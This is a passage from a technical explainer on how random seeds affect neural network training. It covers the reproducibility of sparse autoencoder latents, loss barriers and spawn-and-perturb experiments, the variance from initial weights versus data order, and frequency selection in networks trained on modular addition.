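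Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable latents contribute by masking some latents from one group at a time, which means setting them to zero. They computed the explained variance of the reconstruction, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. They also put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured its loss in predicting the next token. Because unstable latents activate less often, they masked four times as many of them. At the average rates above, this removed about 1.6 times as many activations as masking the stable latents did. Masking unstable latents still changed both measures only slightly, while masking stable ones made both much worse.

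Rarity alone therefore does not explain the weak effect of unstable latents. However, both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that matters greatly for a few legal citations, for example, would hardly change either one.

### A shared subspace with different directions

Although the unstable latents rarely reappear one by one, Gerasimov and colleagues found that they lie in much the same part of the activation space in every run. They measured how widely a set of directions spreads by its effective rank,

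$$\exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\right)$$

where $q_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the matrix of directions, divided by the sum of all its singular values. If the directions spread evenly over ten dimensions, for example, the effective rank is 10. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, equally large sets of unstable and stable latents had effective ranks of about 450 to 500 and about 620.

They then took the $r$ main dimensions of the unstable latents in run $a$ and calculated how much of the unstable latents in run $s$ lies within them:

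$$\frac{\lVert P_a(r)X_s\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert_F^2}$$

The columns of $X_s$ are the unstable directions of run $s$, and $P_a(r)$ projects them onto the dimensions from run $a$. The result was nearly as high with dimensions from run $a$ as with dimensions from run $s$ itself.

This overlap does not prove that the subspace contains real features, because GPT-2's activations vary more in some dimensions than in others, and even arbitrary latents might favour those dimensions in every run. A second test makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier on one run to identify the latents that had no match in any other run, using only the latents' directions. It worked almost as well on other runs, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.73. Labelling every latent as unmatched would score below 0.2. The unmatched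 latents must therefore occupy a region at least partly distinct from the one occupied by the rest of the dictionary.

A synthetic model shows how real features could produce this pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues began with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space and put their directions in the rows of a matrix,

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} D \\ UV \end{bmatrix}$$

The 80 rows of $D$ point in unrelated directions throughout the space. $V$ contains two vectors, which span a plane, and $U$ contains 20 pairs of coefficients, so the 20 rows of $UV$ all lie in that plane. Each artificial activation is the sum of eight of the 100 feature directions, each with strength 1. Autoencoders with eight latents active at a time were then trained on these sums from several random seeds, and the learned directions were compared with the true ones and with each other.

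Training does little to push an autoencoder toward the true directions in the plane, because several combinations of directions give the same sum. Suppose four of the features point at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. An input that contains the features at 0 and 90 degrees contributes the vector $(1,1)$. Latents at 30 and 60 degrees, each with strength 0.73, reproduce it exactly. So does a single latent at 45 degrees with strength 1.41, which uses one active latent instead of two. A feature that points away from all the others has no comparably sparse substitute.

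The results matched this reasoning. The 80 unrelated features had reappearance probabilities near 1 and closely matched the true directions. The 20 features in the plane had a probability of only about 0.25, though their latents spanned subspaces that were more alike across seeds than random ones. This low probability implies that, besides choosing different directions within the plane, the autoencoders learned latents that left wide gaps in it or pointed partly out of it. Four latents spaced 90 degrees apart in the plane would come within 45 degrees of every direction in it, which is close enough to match them all at a threshold of 0.7.

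The autoencoder's errors still contained information about the true features. Consider an input on which exactly one unstable latent is active, and let $\hat{g}$ be what that latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. If the rest of the reconstruction is right, then

$$h - \hat{h} + \hat{g} \approx g$$

where $g$ is the true feature in the plane. Grouping many such vectors into clusters partly recovered the 20 true directions. This works only as a diagnostic, since it requires knowing in advance how many features to look for. Fixing the recovered directions in place and retraining the encoder also did not improve the reconstruction.

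### Dictionary size

Small dictionaries trained with different seeds can match closely. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used only 15 latents to sort the reasoning steps of a language model with 7 billion weights. Their autoencoder worked on activations averaged over sentences. They trained it with five seeds and matched the latents one to one with a cosine threshold of 0.7. On average, 14 of the 15 latents (93.3 per cent) matched.

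In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained two autoencoders with different seeds at each of three dictionary sizes, using the vectors that a Google model produces to represent whole texts. They then counted one-to-one matches between the decoder directions in each pair. The share that matched was 91.8 per cent with 512 latents, 87.0 per cent with 4,096 and 54.5 per cent with 32,768. Each figure comes from a single pair of autoencoders. The largest autoencoders also had 64 active latents instead of 32, so the drop may not be due to size alone.

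While the percentage fell, the number of matching latents rose from 470 to 17,856. Peng and colleagues offer an explanation based on an assumption that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features. Number these features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active. They prove that, under further conditions on the data, a well-trained dictionary of $m$ latents recovers every feature for which

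$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $M$ is the total number of features and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of all the features beyond the $m$ most common. Enlarging the dictionary reduces this sum and brings more features above the line. But the guaranteed number grows more slowly than the dictionary. If $p_i$ falls as $1/i^2$, it grows only with $\sqrt{m}$, so a dictionary 64 times as large is sure to recover about 8 times as many features. The remaining latents may recur too, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

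Consistent with this account, 72.6 per cent of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary had matches in every larger one, up to 131,072 latents. Common latents were also more likely to persist. At three of the larger sizes, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 per cent of the time. Frequency is a weaker predictor of whether a latent recurs under another seed. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a randomly chosen recurring latent was more common than a non-recurring one 61 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Using six statistics from a single run to distinguish the two raised the figure to 87 per cent, and one of these statistics, how crowded a latent is by its neighbours, reached at least 81 per cent by itself.

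The effect of dictionary size on agreement between dictionaries depends on the network and the layer, so a baseline measured on one network or layer cannot be used for another. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less on Pythia-160M. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents rose from 6.2 to 46.8 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 21.9 to 8.8 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2.

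### Autoencoder type and training time

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several types of autoencoder on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active. HierarchicalTopK trains one autoencoder to reconstruct well with several different numbers of active latents. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent, and ReLU uses a penalty to keep activations sparse.

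| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |

At around 60 active latents, the autoencoder types that reconstruct better are also less stable. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap between ReLU autoencoders than between TopK ones. They attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the loss, and suggest that TopK increases it because its output jumps when a latent enters or leaves the top $k$. Allowing more active latents also lowers agreement. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active latents, 56 per cent with 128 and nearly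 zero with 256.

Short training also makes dictionaries disagree, and the reconstruction error does not reveal this. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained autoencoders on a small Transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. Similarity here is the average cosine between each latent and its closest counterpart, and two random dictionaries would score about 0.30. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, when computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries is still within 1.5 per cent of the level expected by chance.

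Longer training reduces the disagreement but may not remove it. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

### Artefacts or alternative bases

Unstable latents could be artefacts, arbitrary directions that an autoencoder learns because it has more latents than it needs. They could also be alternative bases, different sets of directions that describe the same real structure, as in the synthetic model.

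The best evidence that some unstable latents are artefacts comes from an experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues. They pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. A dictionary built from the least likely latents did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the activations well without starting from unstable latents.

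A readable description of an unmatched latent, like that of the Supreme Court latent, is weak evidence that the network uses the feature. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but many of the remaining latents still received descriptions that scored well.

The recurring subspace is better evidence for alternative bases. So is the link between instability and crowding, since a latent with close neighbours is easier to replace. Further training of the pooled dictionary also made some of its latents less likely to reappear, which suggests that less reproducible directions can help reconstruction. But the synthetic model shows only that alternative bases can produce unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that every unstable latent in a real network arises this way.

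Both explanations probably apply to some latents. Under either one, an unstable latent can't be counted as a feature that one network has and another lacks, because a second autoencoder trained on the same network would probably miss it too. If the latents are alternative bases, however, the subspace they span is still worth comparing. Paulo and Belrose conclude more broadly that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose activations rather than a complete list of the features a network uses. The stable latents are consistent with the view of Peng and colleagues that some features are more than a convenient choice.

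### The same-network baseline

Comparing networks A and B requires at least two autoencoders on each, trained with different seeds. The match rate between two dictionaries from the same network shows how much agreement the tool can produce when the network is the same. Suppose this rate is 30 per cent for both networks. If 30 per cent of latents also match between A and B, the comparison gives no evidence that the networks differ. If 25 per cent match, the tool explains 70 of the 75 percentage points of mismatch and leaves 5 unexplained.

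The match rates are comparable only if they all come from the same score. Matching between networks uses correlations between activations rather than cosines, so the baseline should too. The autoencoders should be of the same type and size, with the same number of active latents and amount of training. Reporting several scores also helps. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three, ranging from the average of each latent's highest cosine to the strict test of Paulo and Belrose.

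Peng and colleagues compared two different text-embedding models, using 131,072 latents for each. About 11,000 pairs of latents, or 8 per cent of the dictionary, had activations that correlated at 0.7 or more. Some of the mismatch may come from the autoencoders, because two dictionaries for the same model matched on only 54.5 per cent of directions at a quarter of that size. There is no same-model baseline at the full size, so we cannot tell how much of the mismatch is due to the models and how much to the autoencoders.

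The tool can also make agreement look too high. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same random seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. They suspect that the shared seed is why other researchers could match latents between neighbouring layers so well. Liu found that restarting inactive latents during training briefly raised the similarity between runs to 0.888, before it fell below the level reached without restarts. The score expected from random dictionaries is a useful lower reference point, but detecting agreement caused by a shared seed requires autoencoders trained with different seeds.

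Even a good baseline doesn't correct for differences in how two networks scale their activations. If B's activations are a rotated copy of A's, rotating A's dictionary gives the same reconstruction error and sparsity on B, so the match rate between the networks should be close to the baseline. If B's activations are also stretched in some directions, the squared error gives those directions more weight, and the autoencoder may learn different latents even though a linear map still relates the two sets of activations exactly.

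Reappearance probabilities make it possible to compare networks using only their more stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues propose using stability across seeds to select latents that reflect the network. If a latent recurs in nearly all of network A's dictionaries but has no counterpart in any of several dictionaries for network B, it is much better evidence that the networks differ than a latent that has no match when only one dictionary from each is compared.

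## Random initialisation and data order

Sparse autoencoders add differences of their own, but networks trained from different random seeds also differ in ways that don't depend on the tool used to study them, such as their answers to the HANS sentences. A new seed usually changes several random choices at once, including the initial weights and the order of the data, so researchers have to vary each one separately to find out which matters.

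### What differs between two runs

*A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) uses the term "randomness factors" for the choices in training that can vary from run to run. The most obvious are the initial weights and the order of the examples. The order also determines which examples share a batch, the small group from which the optimiser computes each step. Image classifiers are usually also trained with data augmentation, which randomly shifts, flips or partly covers each picture.

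Hardware can cause differences that the seed does not control. A graphics processor may add up a long list of numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

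The order of the data matters for a similar reason, since each step of training starts from the weights that the previous step left. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the loss on batch 1 at the current weights and $H_1$ the matrix of its second derivatives, and let $g_2$ and $H_2$ be the same for batch 2. With learning rate $\eta$, taking batch 1 before batch 2 instead of after it changes the resulting weights by about

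$$\eta^2(H_2 g_1 - H_1 g_2)$$

For example, take a single weight that starts at $w=1$, a learning rate of 0.1, and the losses $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ for batch 1 and $w^2$ for batch 2. Training on batch 1 and then batch 2 gives $w=0.80$, and the reverse order gives $w=0.82$. This difference is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so swapping two batches changes the weights much less than a training step does.

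In language models, the data seed can change the training sequences themselves as well as their order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs of the Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. The training software shuffles the documents and then packs them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new data seed produces new sequences, in which a document may break at a different place or follow a different document. *PolyPythias* therefore uses the term "batch composition" instead of "data order". If two runs with different data seeds differ, the cause may be the text around each document as well as when the model saw it.

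### How a small difference grows

Rounding errors and swapped batches change the weights only slightly, so they can matter only if training amplifies them. A loss with one weight and two equally good minima shows how this can happen:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{4}(w^2-1)^2$$

The minima lie at $w=1$ and $w=-1$, with a hilltop between them at $w=0$. One step of gradient descent changes $w$ to $w + \eta(w - w^3)$. Near the hilltop $w^3$ is negligible, so with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ each step multiplies $w$ by about 1.1. Two runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 reach about 0.12 and −0.12 after 50 steps and end at opposite minima.

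The same small change has no lasting effect later in training. Near $w=1$, each step multiplies the difference between two runs by 0.8, so a change of 0.002 soon disappears. It would also make no difference to a run that started at $w=0.3$, well away from the hilltop. How sensitive a real network is to small changes therefore depends on whether its weights start near many such ridges, and only experiments can show whether they do.

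### The loss barrier

To tell whether two runs ended in different minima, researchers often use the loss barrier. It is the greatest rise in loss on the straight line between the weights of two trained networks, above the interpolated loss of the two. For final weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and training loss $\ell$, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write it as

$$\sup_{\alpha\in(0,1)} \Big[\ell(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Big]$$

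As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the weights move from one network to the other. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly connected, and every mixture of their weights works about as well as one would expect from the two networks. In the one-weight example, the line from −1 to 1 passes over the hilltop, where the loss is 0.25, so the barrier is also 0.25.

A high barrier doesn't prove that two networks compute different things. For example, suppose network A has one input $x$ and two ReLU neurons. The first neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the second computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the output is the first minus the second, which equals $x$. Network B is the same network with its neurons swapped, so it also outputs $x$. Both the incoming and the outgoing weights are $(1,-1)$ in A and $(-1,1)$ in B. Halfway between the networks, every weight is zero, so the output is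 zero too. If the task is to reproduce inputs of 1 and −1 and the loss is the squared error, the barrier is 1, although the two networks compute the same function with the same features. Reordering B's neurons to match A's removes the barrier.

Kwok and colleagues summarise the short history of this kind of comparison. In 2020 Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a network for a while, made two copies, and continued training each with its own random batches and augmentation. Copies made very early ended with a barrier between them, while copies made later remained linearly connected. Entezari and colleagues (2022) and Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) found that networks with different initial weights can also be linearly connected once the neurons of one are reordered to match the other's.

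### The spawn-and-perturb experiment

In the experiment of Frankle and colleagues, the random differences continued until the end of training. It therefore could not show how large a difference has to be, or at what point in training it has its effect. Kwok and colleagues replaced the continuing randomness with a single small change:

1. Choose the starting weights, either at random or from a network that has already had some training.
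2. Train the network until a chosen time $t$.
3. Copy it, and add noise of a chosen size to the weights of the copy.
4. Train both networks to the end with the same batches in the same order, the same augmentation and deterministic hardware operations.
5. Measure how far apart the two have ended.

Kwok and colleagues used two kinds of noise. Batch noise points in the direction of the gradient from one extra batch, so it imitates one more training step. Gaussian noise points in a random direction and has the same proportions between layers as the initial weights. They measured the outcome by the distance between the weights, the loss barrier before and after reordering the neurons, and a version of CKA.

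The main test used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Batch noise at the very start of training produced large barriers even at 0.01 per cent of the scale of the initial weights. Changing a single weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through training, only noise as large as 10 per cent of the initial scale still produced a barrier.

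The direction of the change made little difference at the start. Networks tolerated Gaussian noise somewhat better than batch noise, but at initialisation both led to high barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the early sensitivity comes mainly from the state of the network. In terms of the one-weight example, a randomly initialised network seems to lie close to ridges in many directions.

The example is less accurate about the speed of the separation. If the loss surface were approximately quadratic, a small change $\epsilon$ could grow exponentially, as $\lVert\epsilon\rVert e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ depends on the curvature. Kwok and colleagues did not find exponential growth in either the distance between the weights or the barrier. Exponential growth would also have kept the curves for different sizes of noise in proportion to their starting distances, but the curves were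 nearly indistinguishable. It is unknown what drives the separation at the observed rate.

Ordinary training should be at least as unstable as this experiment suggests, because it keeps adding new random differences. Kwok and colleagues checked this and found that networks sensitive to a single change were also sensitive to ordinary differences in batches and augmentation.

### What reordering the neurons repairs

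The barrier between the original and the altered copy might exist only because their neurons ended up in a different order. To test this, Kwok and colleagues used the matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues, which search for the order of one network's neurons that brings its weights or activations closest to the other's. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers.

This result differs from earlier studies, in which the same kind of matching at least partly reduced the barrier between networks with different initial weights. Independently initialised networks have their neurons in arbitrary order, so differences in order alone account for some of the barrier between them. The copies in the spawn-and-perturb experiment started with their neurons in the same order. If reordering cannot reduce the barrier between the trained copies, their neurons probably do different things.

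This evidence is not conclusive. The search doesn't always find the best order, so the barrier after matching is only an upper limit on the barrier the best order would give. Kwok and colleagues think a better search is unlikely to change the conclusion, because the same method does help with independently initialised networks. Reordering also cannot undo a rotation of the activations, even a harmless one.

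### Width, depth, warm-up and earlier training

The sensitivity at the start of training depends on how the network is built and trained. Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes to the ResNet-20 recipe. The unmodified recipe begins with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from a low value over the first 2 per cent of the run. A warm-up ten times as long made the outcome more stable, and so did batches four times as large. The optimiser Adam made it less stable than plain gradient descent on batches. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, also reduced stability.

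The largest improvement came from a network with fewer but wider layers and about the same number of weights. Because width and depth changed together, the comparison does not show which was responsible. Kwok and colleagues suggest width, because very wide networks train more like linear models, for which small changes stay small. Even the wide, shallow network with the long warm-up ended with barriers when the noise came at the very beginning.

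Networks already trained on another task are much less sensitive. A ResNet-50 trained first on CIFAR-100 and then on CIFAR-10 tolerated larger changes than a randomly initialised network. The benefit depended on the amount of earlier training and on the tasks. Transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse.

For language models, however, more pre-training sometimes reduced stability. Kwok and colleagues took versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training and trained each further on several language tasks. The versions with the most pre-training had the highest barriers on two of these tasks, QNLI and RTE, in which the model judges whether one text follows from or answers another. The team saw a similar effect when they trained the language model OLMo further on mathematical word problems. They suspect that long pre-training can fit a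 model so closely to its original text that small changes disturb it more, but they did not test this explanation.

These results, and the variation in HANS scores among McCoy and colleagues' BERT networks, suggest that shared pre-trained weights make later runs less alike than is commonly thought.

### Varying one source at a time

Since changing one weight can send training to a different minimum, each source of randomness alone might be enough to produce the usual variation between runs. Keller Jordan tested this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* by using separate seeds for the initial weights, data order and augmentation of a CIFAR-10 classifier. With all three seeds fixed, training produced the same network every time. Jordan then varied one seed while keeping the other two fixed, and compared the spread in test accuracy with the spread when all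 three varied. Each condition had 4,000 runs.

In short training runs, the three sources of randomness (initial weights, data order and augmentation) seemed to contribute separately to the variance in accuracy. After one epoch, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.33 points with all three seeds varying, and varying any one alone gave 25 to 40 per cent less variance. After four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.45 points with all three varying and 0.38 with only the initial weights varying. From about 32 epochs on, the difference had almost disappeared. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.160 points with all three varying and 0.158 with only the initial weights varying, which was not a statistically significant difference. Varying only the data order or only the augmentation also produced about the same variance.

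Jordan also found that the source of the change hardly mattered. In one test, two runs had identical seeds, but one had a single initial weight multiplied by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the two networks disagreed on 5.14 per cent of the test images on average, compared with 5.19 per cent for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch, or only the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect. Changes made later in training caused fewer disagreements.

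One might expect the variance to split into shares, such as 50 per cent for the initial weights, 30 for the data order and 20 for the augmentation. But if each source alone produces nearly all the variance, the three shares would add up to almost 300 per cent. The analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, shows what has gone wrong. Let the accuracy $Y$ depend on independent seeds $I$ for the initial weights, $D$ for the data order and $A$ for the augmentation. Its variance is then the sum

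$$V_I + V_D + V_A + V_{ID} + V_{IA} + V_{DA} + V_{IDA}$$

The term $V_D$ measures how much accuracy, averaged over all initial weights and augmentations, varies between data orders. Terms with several letters measure effects that depend on the combination of those factors. Fixing $D$ and $A$, and averaging the resulting variance over their fixed values, removes $V_D$, $V_A$ and $V_{DA}$. If the variance stays the same, those three terms must be close to zero. Repeating the argument for the other two pairs leaves only $V_{IDA}$.

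In long training runs like Jordan's, the effect of a data order depends on the initial weights and augmentation that go with it, so no order is good or bad by itself. Data order's share of the randomness is close to zero if one counts only what fixing the order would remove, and close to 100 per cent if one counts everything that varying the order alone can produce. The same is true of three coins when the outcome is whether the number of heads is odd or even. Flipping one coin while the other two stay fixed makes the outcome completely random, and flipping all three makes it no more random, so it would be pointless to ask what share of the randomness is due to the third coin.

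Earlier studies disagreed about which source of randomness matters most. According to Jordan's summary, Fort and colleagues (2019) found that the data order affected predictions less than the initial weights did, at least when the learning rate was below its best value. Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that fixing the initial weights made predictions more alike, but fixing the order did not. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) reported a larger effect for the order. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing a single bit in the initial weights produced the full amount of disagreement. Jordan confirmed this last result only for long training, so differences in training length could explain some of the conflict.

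Data augmentation is a source of random differences between networks, but it can also make them more alike. Jordan compared classifiers trained without augmentation to classifiers trained with augmentation on a fifth of the data. Both averaged 87.5 per cent accuracy, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation, for reasons Jordan did not determine.

### Runs that differ only in data order

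Even when the initial weights are fixed, the order of the data can determine whether a network finds a solution that works on new kinds of input. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) took image networks pretrained on images and captions with a method called CLIP, and trained them to decide whether two objects in a picture were identical. In the most successful set-up, they trained a Vision Transformer on 6,400 pictures of black squiggles, then tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. The median accuracy over five seeds was at least 96.7 per cent on each.

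One of the five runs did much worse on all three. In another set-up, a ResNet-50 trained on handwritten characters, two of the five runs did much worse. In both cases the results fell into two groups, which suggests that training had found two kinds of solution. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference to the data order, because every run began with the same pre-trained weights. But each network also had a new linear classifier on top, and if its initial weights were random, they would be a second source of variation.

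Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the order in which a network sees particular examples is important for learning the abstract relation, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. A different order slightly changes each update to the network, and Jordan's results suggest that any other small change might have had the same effect. To show that a particular order helps, researchers would have to repeat training with that order while varying other small details, and find that it usually leads to the better solution.

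For language models trained from scratch, the PolyPythias collection includes runs in which only the weight seed or only the data seed varies. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used three runs of each kind, all with 160 million weights. They wanted to know which training texts move a model toward its final weights. If $\theta_t$ are the weights before step $t$ and $\theta^*$ the weights at the end of the run, the contribution of the batch at that step is

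$$\lVert\theta^*-\theta_t\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

A training step's contribution is positive if it brings the weights closer to their final values. Nishida and colleagues used saved versions of the model to estimate how much each text contributed, and sorted the texts into 26 subject areas such as science, finance and literature. At each stage of training, they then recorded the most common subjects among the 5 per cent of texts with the highest contributions and the 5 per cent with the lowest.

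The three runs went through nearly the same sequence of subjects when only the initial weights varied. The broad sequence was also the same when only the data seed varied, but one run deviated somewhat in the subjects with the lowest contributions. Nishida and colleagues suggest that the data order may matter somewhat more than the initial weights.

A single deviating run out of three is weak support for this. The comparison is also uneven, because only runs with the same data seed see the same texts at the same stage, so some extra variation would appear even if the order had no effect on the model. The data seed also changes how documents are packed into sequences. Each model's progress is measured only against its own final weights, so two models could move toward their final weights on the same kinds of text and still end with different features.

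### From weights and predictions to features

Most of these experiments compare weights or predictions, so they give only indirect evidence about features. Test accuracy is the least informative measure. For CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for 64 epochs, Jordan estimated that the standard deviation in accuracy would fall from 0.15 to about 0.03 points with unlimited test images. Most of the variance in the three-seed experiment therefore reflects which images each network happened to get wrong. Networks could differ on those images because they learned different features, or because they weighted the same features slightly differently.

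Kwok and colleagues got closer to measuring features by comparing activations near the end of the network. They used a form of CKA that gives the difference between two networks as an angle, from 0 degrees for perfectly similar representations to 90 degrees for unrelated ones. Earlier and larger changes to the weights led to larger angles, and pairs with larger angles also tended to have higher barriers. The networks therefore differed in how they represented images as well as in their final weights. But CKA also falls when two networks scale the same features differently, so the angle doesn't measure how many features they shared.

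Low barriers do not guarantee equal representations either, since networks with no barrier between them still had angles above zero. When language models were trained further, the distance between their weights had little or no relation to the barrier, although the two were closely related in the small image classifiers. A measure based on weights can therefore rank pairs of networks differently from one based on their representations.

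Tests on unusual images also hint that random seeds affect features. Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their seeds. After removing the noise from finite test sets, the estimated standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. Runs that did well on ImageNet-Sketch also tended to do well on ImageNet-R, which also contains many drawings, though accuracy on one explained only 14 per cent of the variance on the other. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was almost unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet, which contains photographs. Jordan suggests that ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R depend on similar features, which some runs would then have learned better than others. All the random choices varied together in these runs, so the results do not distinguish the effect of the initial weights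 from that of the data order.

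## Which features the random seed decides

A tiny change at the start of training can lead a network to a different solution, but the solutions may still have much in common. A natural hypothesis is that the seed determines which alternative a network learns when several serve the task equally well, but has little effect when one is better or easier to learn. To test this, researchers must know which alternatives are equal before looking at what the networks learned. Otherwise they could explain any feature that varied between seeds by calling the alternatives equal, and no result could disprove the hypothesis. Nobody can list the alternatives in advance for photographs or text, but for addition modulo a prime number it is possible to list them and prove that they are equal.

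### Addition modulo 113

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network receives $a$ and $b$ and has to name the result $c$. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small Transformer trained on this task finds the answer. It arranges the numbers in circles, each with its own frequency. With $p=113$, the circle of frequency $k$ puts the number $t$ at the point

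$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k t}{p},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k t}{p}\right)$$

so that adding 1 to $t$ moves the point by $k/113$ of a full turn. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. With $\omega_k = 2\pi k/p$, the identity

$$\cos \omega_k(a+b) = \cos\omega_k a\,\cos\omega_k b - \sin\omega_k a\,\sin\omega_k b$$

gives the position of $a+b$ from products of the coordinates of $a$ and $b$, and a similar identity gives the sine. The network's score for a candidate answer $c$ is roughly

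$$s(c) = \sum_{k\in K}\cos\omega_k(a+b-c)$$

where $K$ is the set of frequencies it uses. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

With a single frequency, the correct answer outscores some wrong answers by only a tiny margin. At frequency 1, an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. At frequency 41 the same wrong answer scores −0.65, so using both frequencies separates the two answers much better. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that trained networks need several circles. With only one circle kept, the network failed at the task. With two the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero.

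There are 56 different frequencies to choose from, because $k$ and $113-k$ give the same circle traversed in opposite directions. None of the 56 is better than another, because the task has a symmetry. Multiplying every number $t$ by a fixed number $u$ from 1 to 112 keeps all the sums correct, since $a+b=c$ implies $ua+ub=uc$. Because 113 is prime, this only shuffles the numbers. Frequency $k$ puts $ut$ where frequency $ku$ puts $t$, so the shuffle also exchanges the frequencies. With $u=5$, for example, frequency 1 becomes 5, and frequency 30 becomes 150, which is the same as 37. Some choice of $u$ turns any given frequency into any other. The usual random initial weights are drawn the same way for every number, so every frequency has the same chance of being learned. This holds if the training examples are all the possible sums or a random selection of them, although a particular selection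 might favour some frequencies by accident.

Suppose a network uses five frequencies, like the one Nanda and colleagues analysed. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five of the 56 possible frequencies. If all these sets were equally likely, two networks trained from different seeds would share $5\times5/56$, or about 0.45, frequencies on average, and 61 per cent of pairs would have no frequency in common, even though both networks add perfectly.

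The symmetry makes all single frequencies equal, but not all sets of five. Multiplying by $u$ links each set to only 55 others, so the sets fall into 68,211 families, and the symmetry doesn't imply that different families do equally well. By the formula above, the correct answer scores 5 with any set. The best wrong answer scores 4.92 with frequencies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but only 2.98 with frequencies 1, 3, 9, 27 and 32, so the second set needs much smaller weights to reach the same confidence. If training favours sets with a wide margin, the first frequency is arbitrary but the others are partly constrained.

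### How the initial weights select frequencies

Random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. Ding and colleagues measured how much in a network that represents each number $n$ by a vector $\mathbf{E}_n$ of 128 adjustable entries, followed by two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The strength of frequency $k$ is $\lVert\mathbf{F}_k\rVert^2$, where

$$\mathbf{F}_k = \sum_{n=0}^{p-1} e^{-2\pi i k n/p}\,\mathbf{E}_n$$

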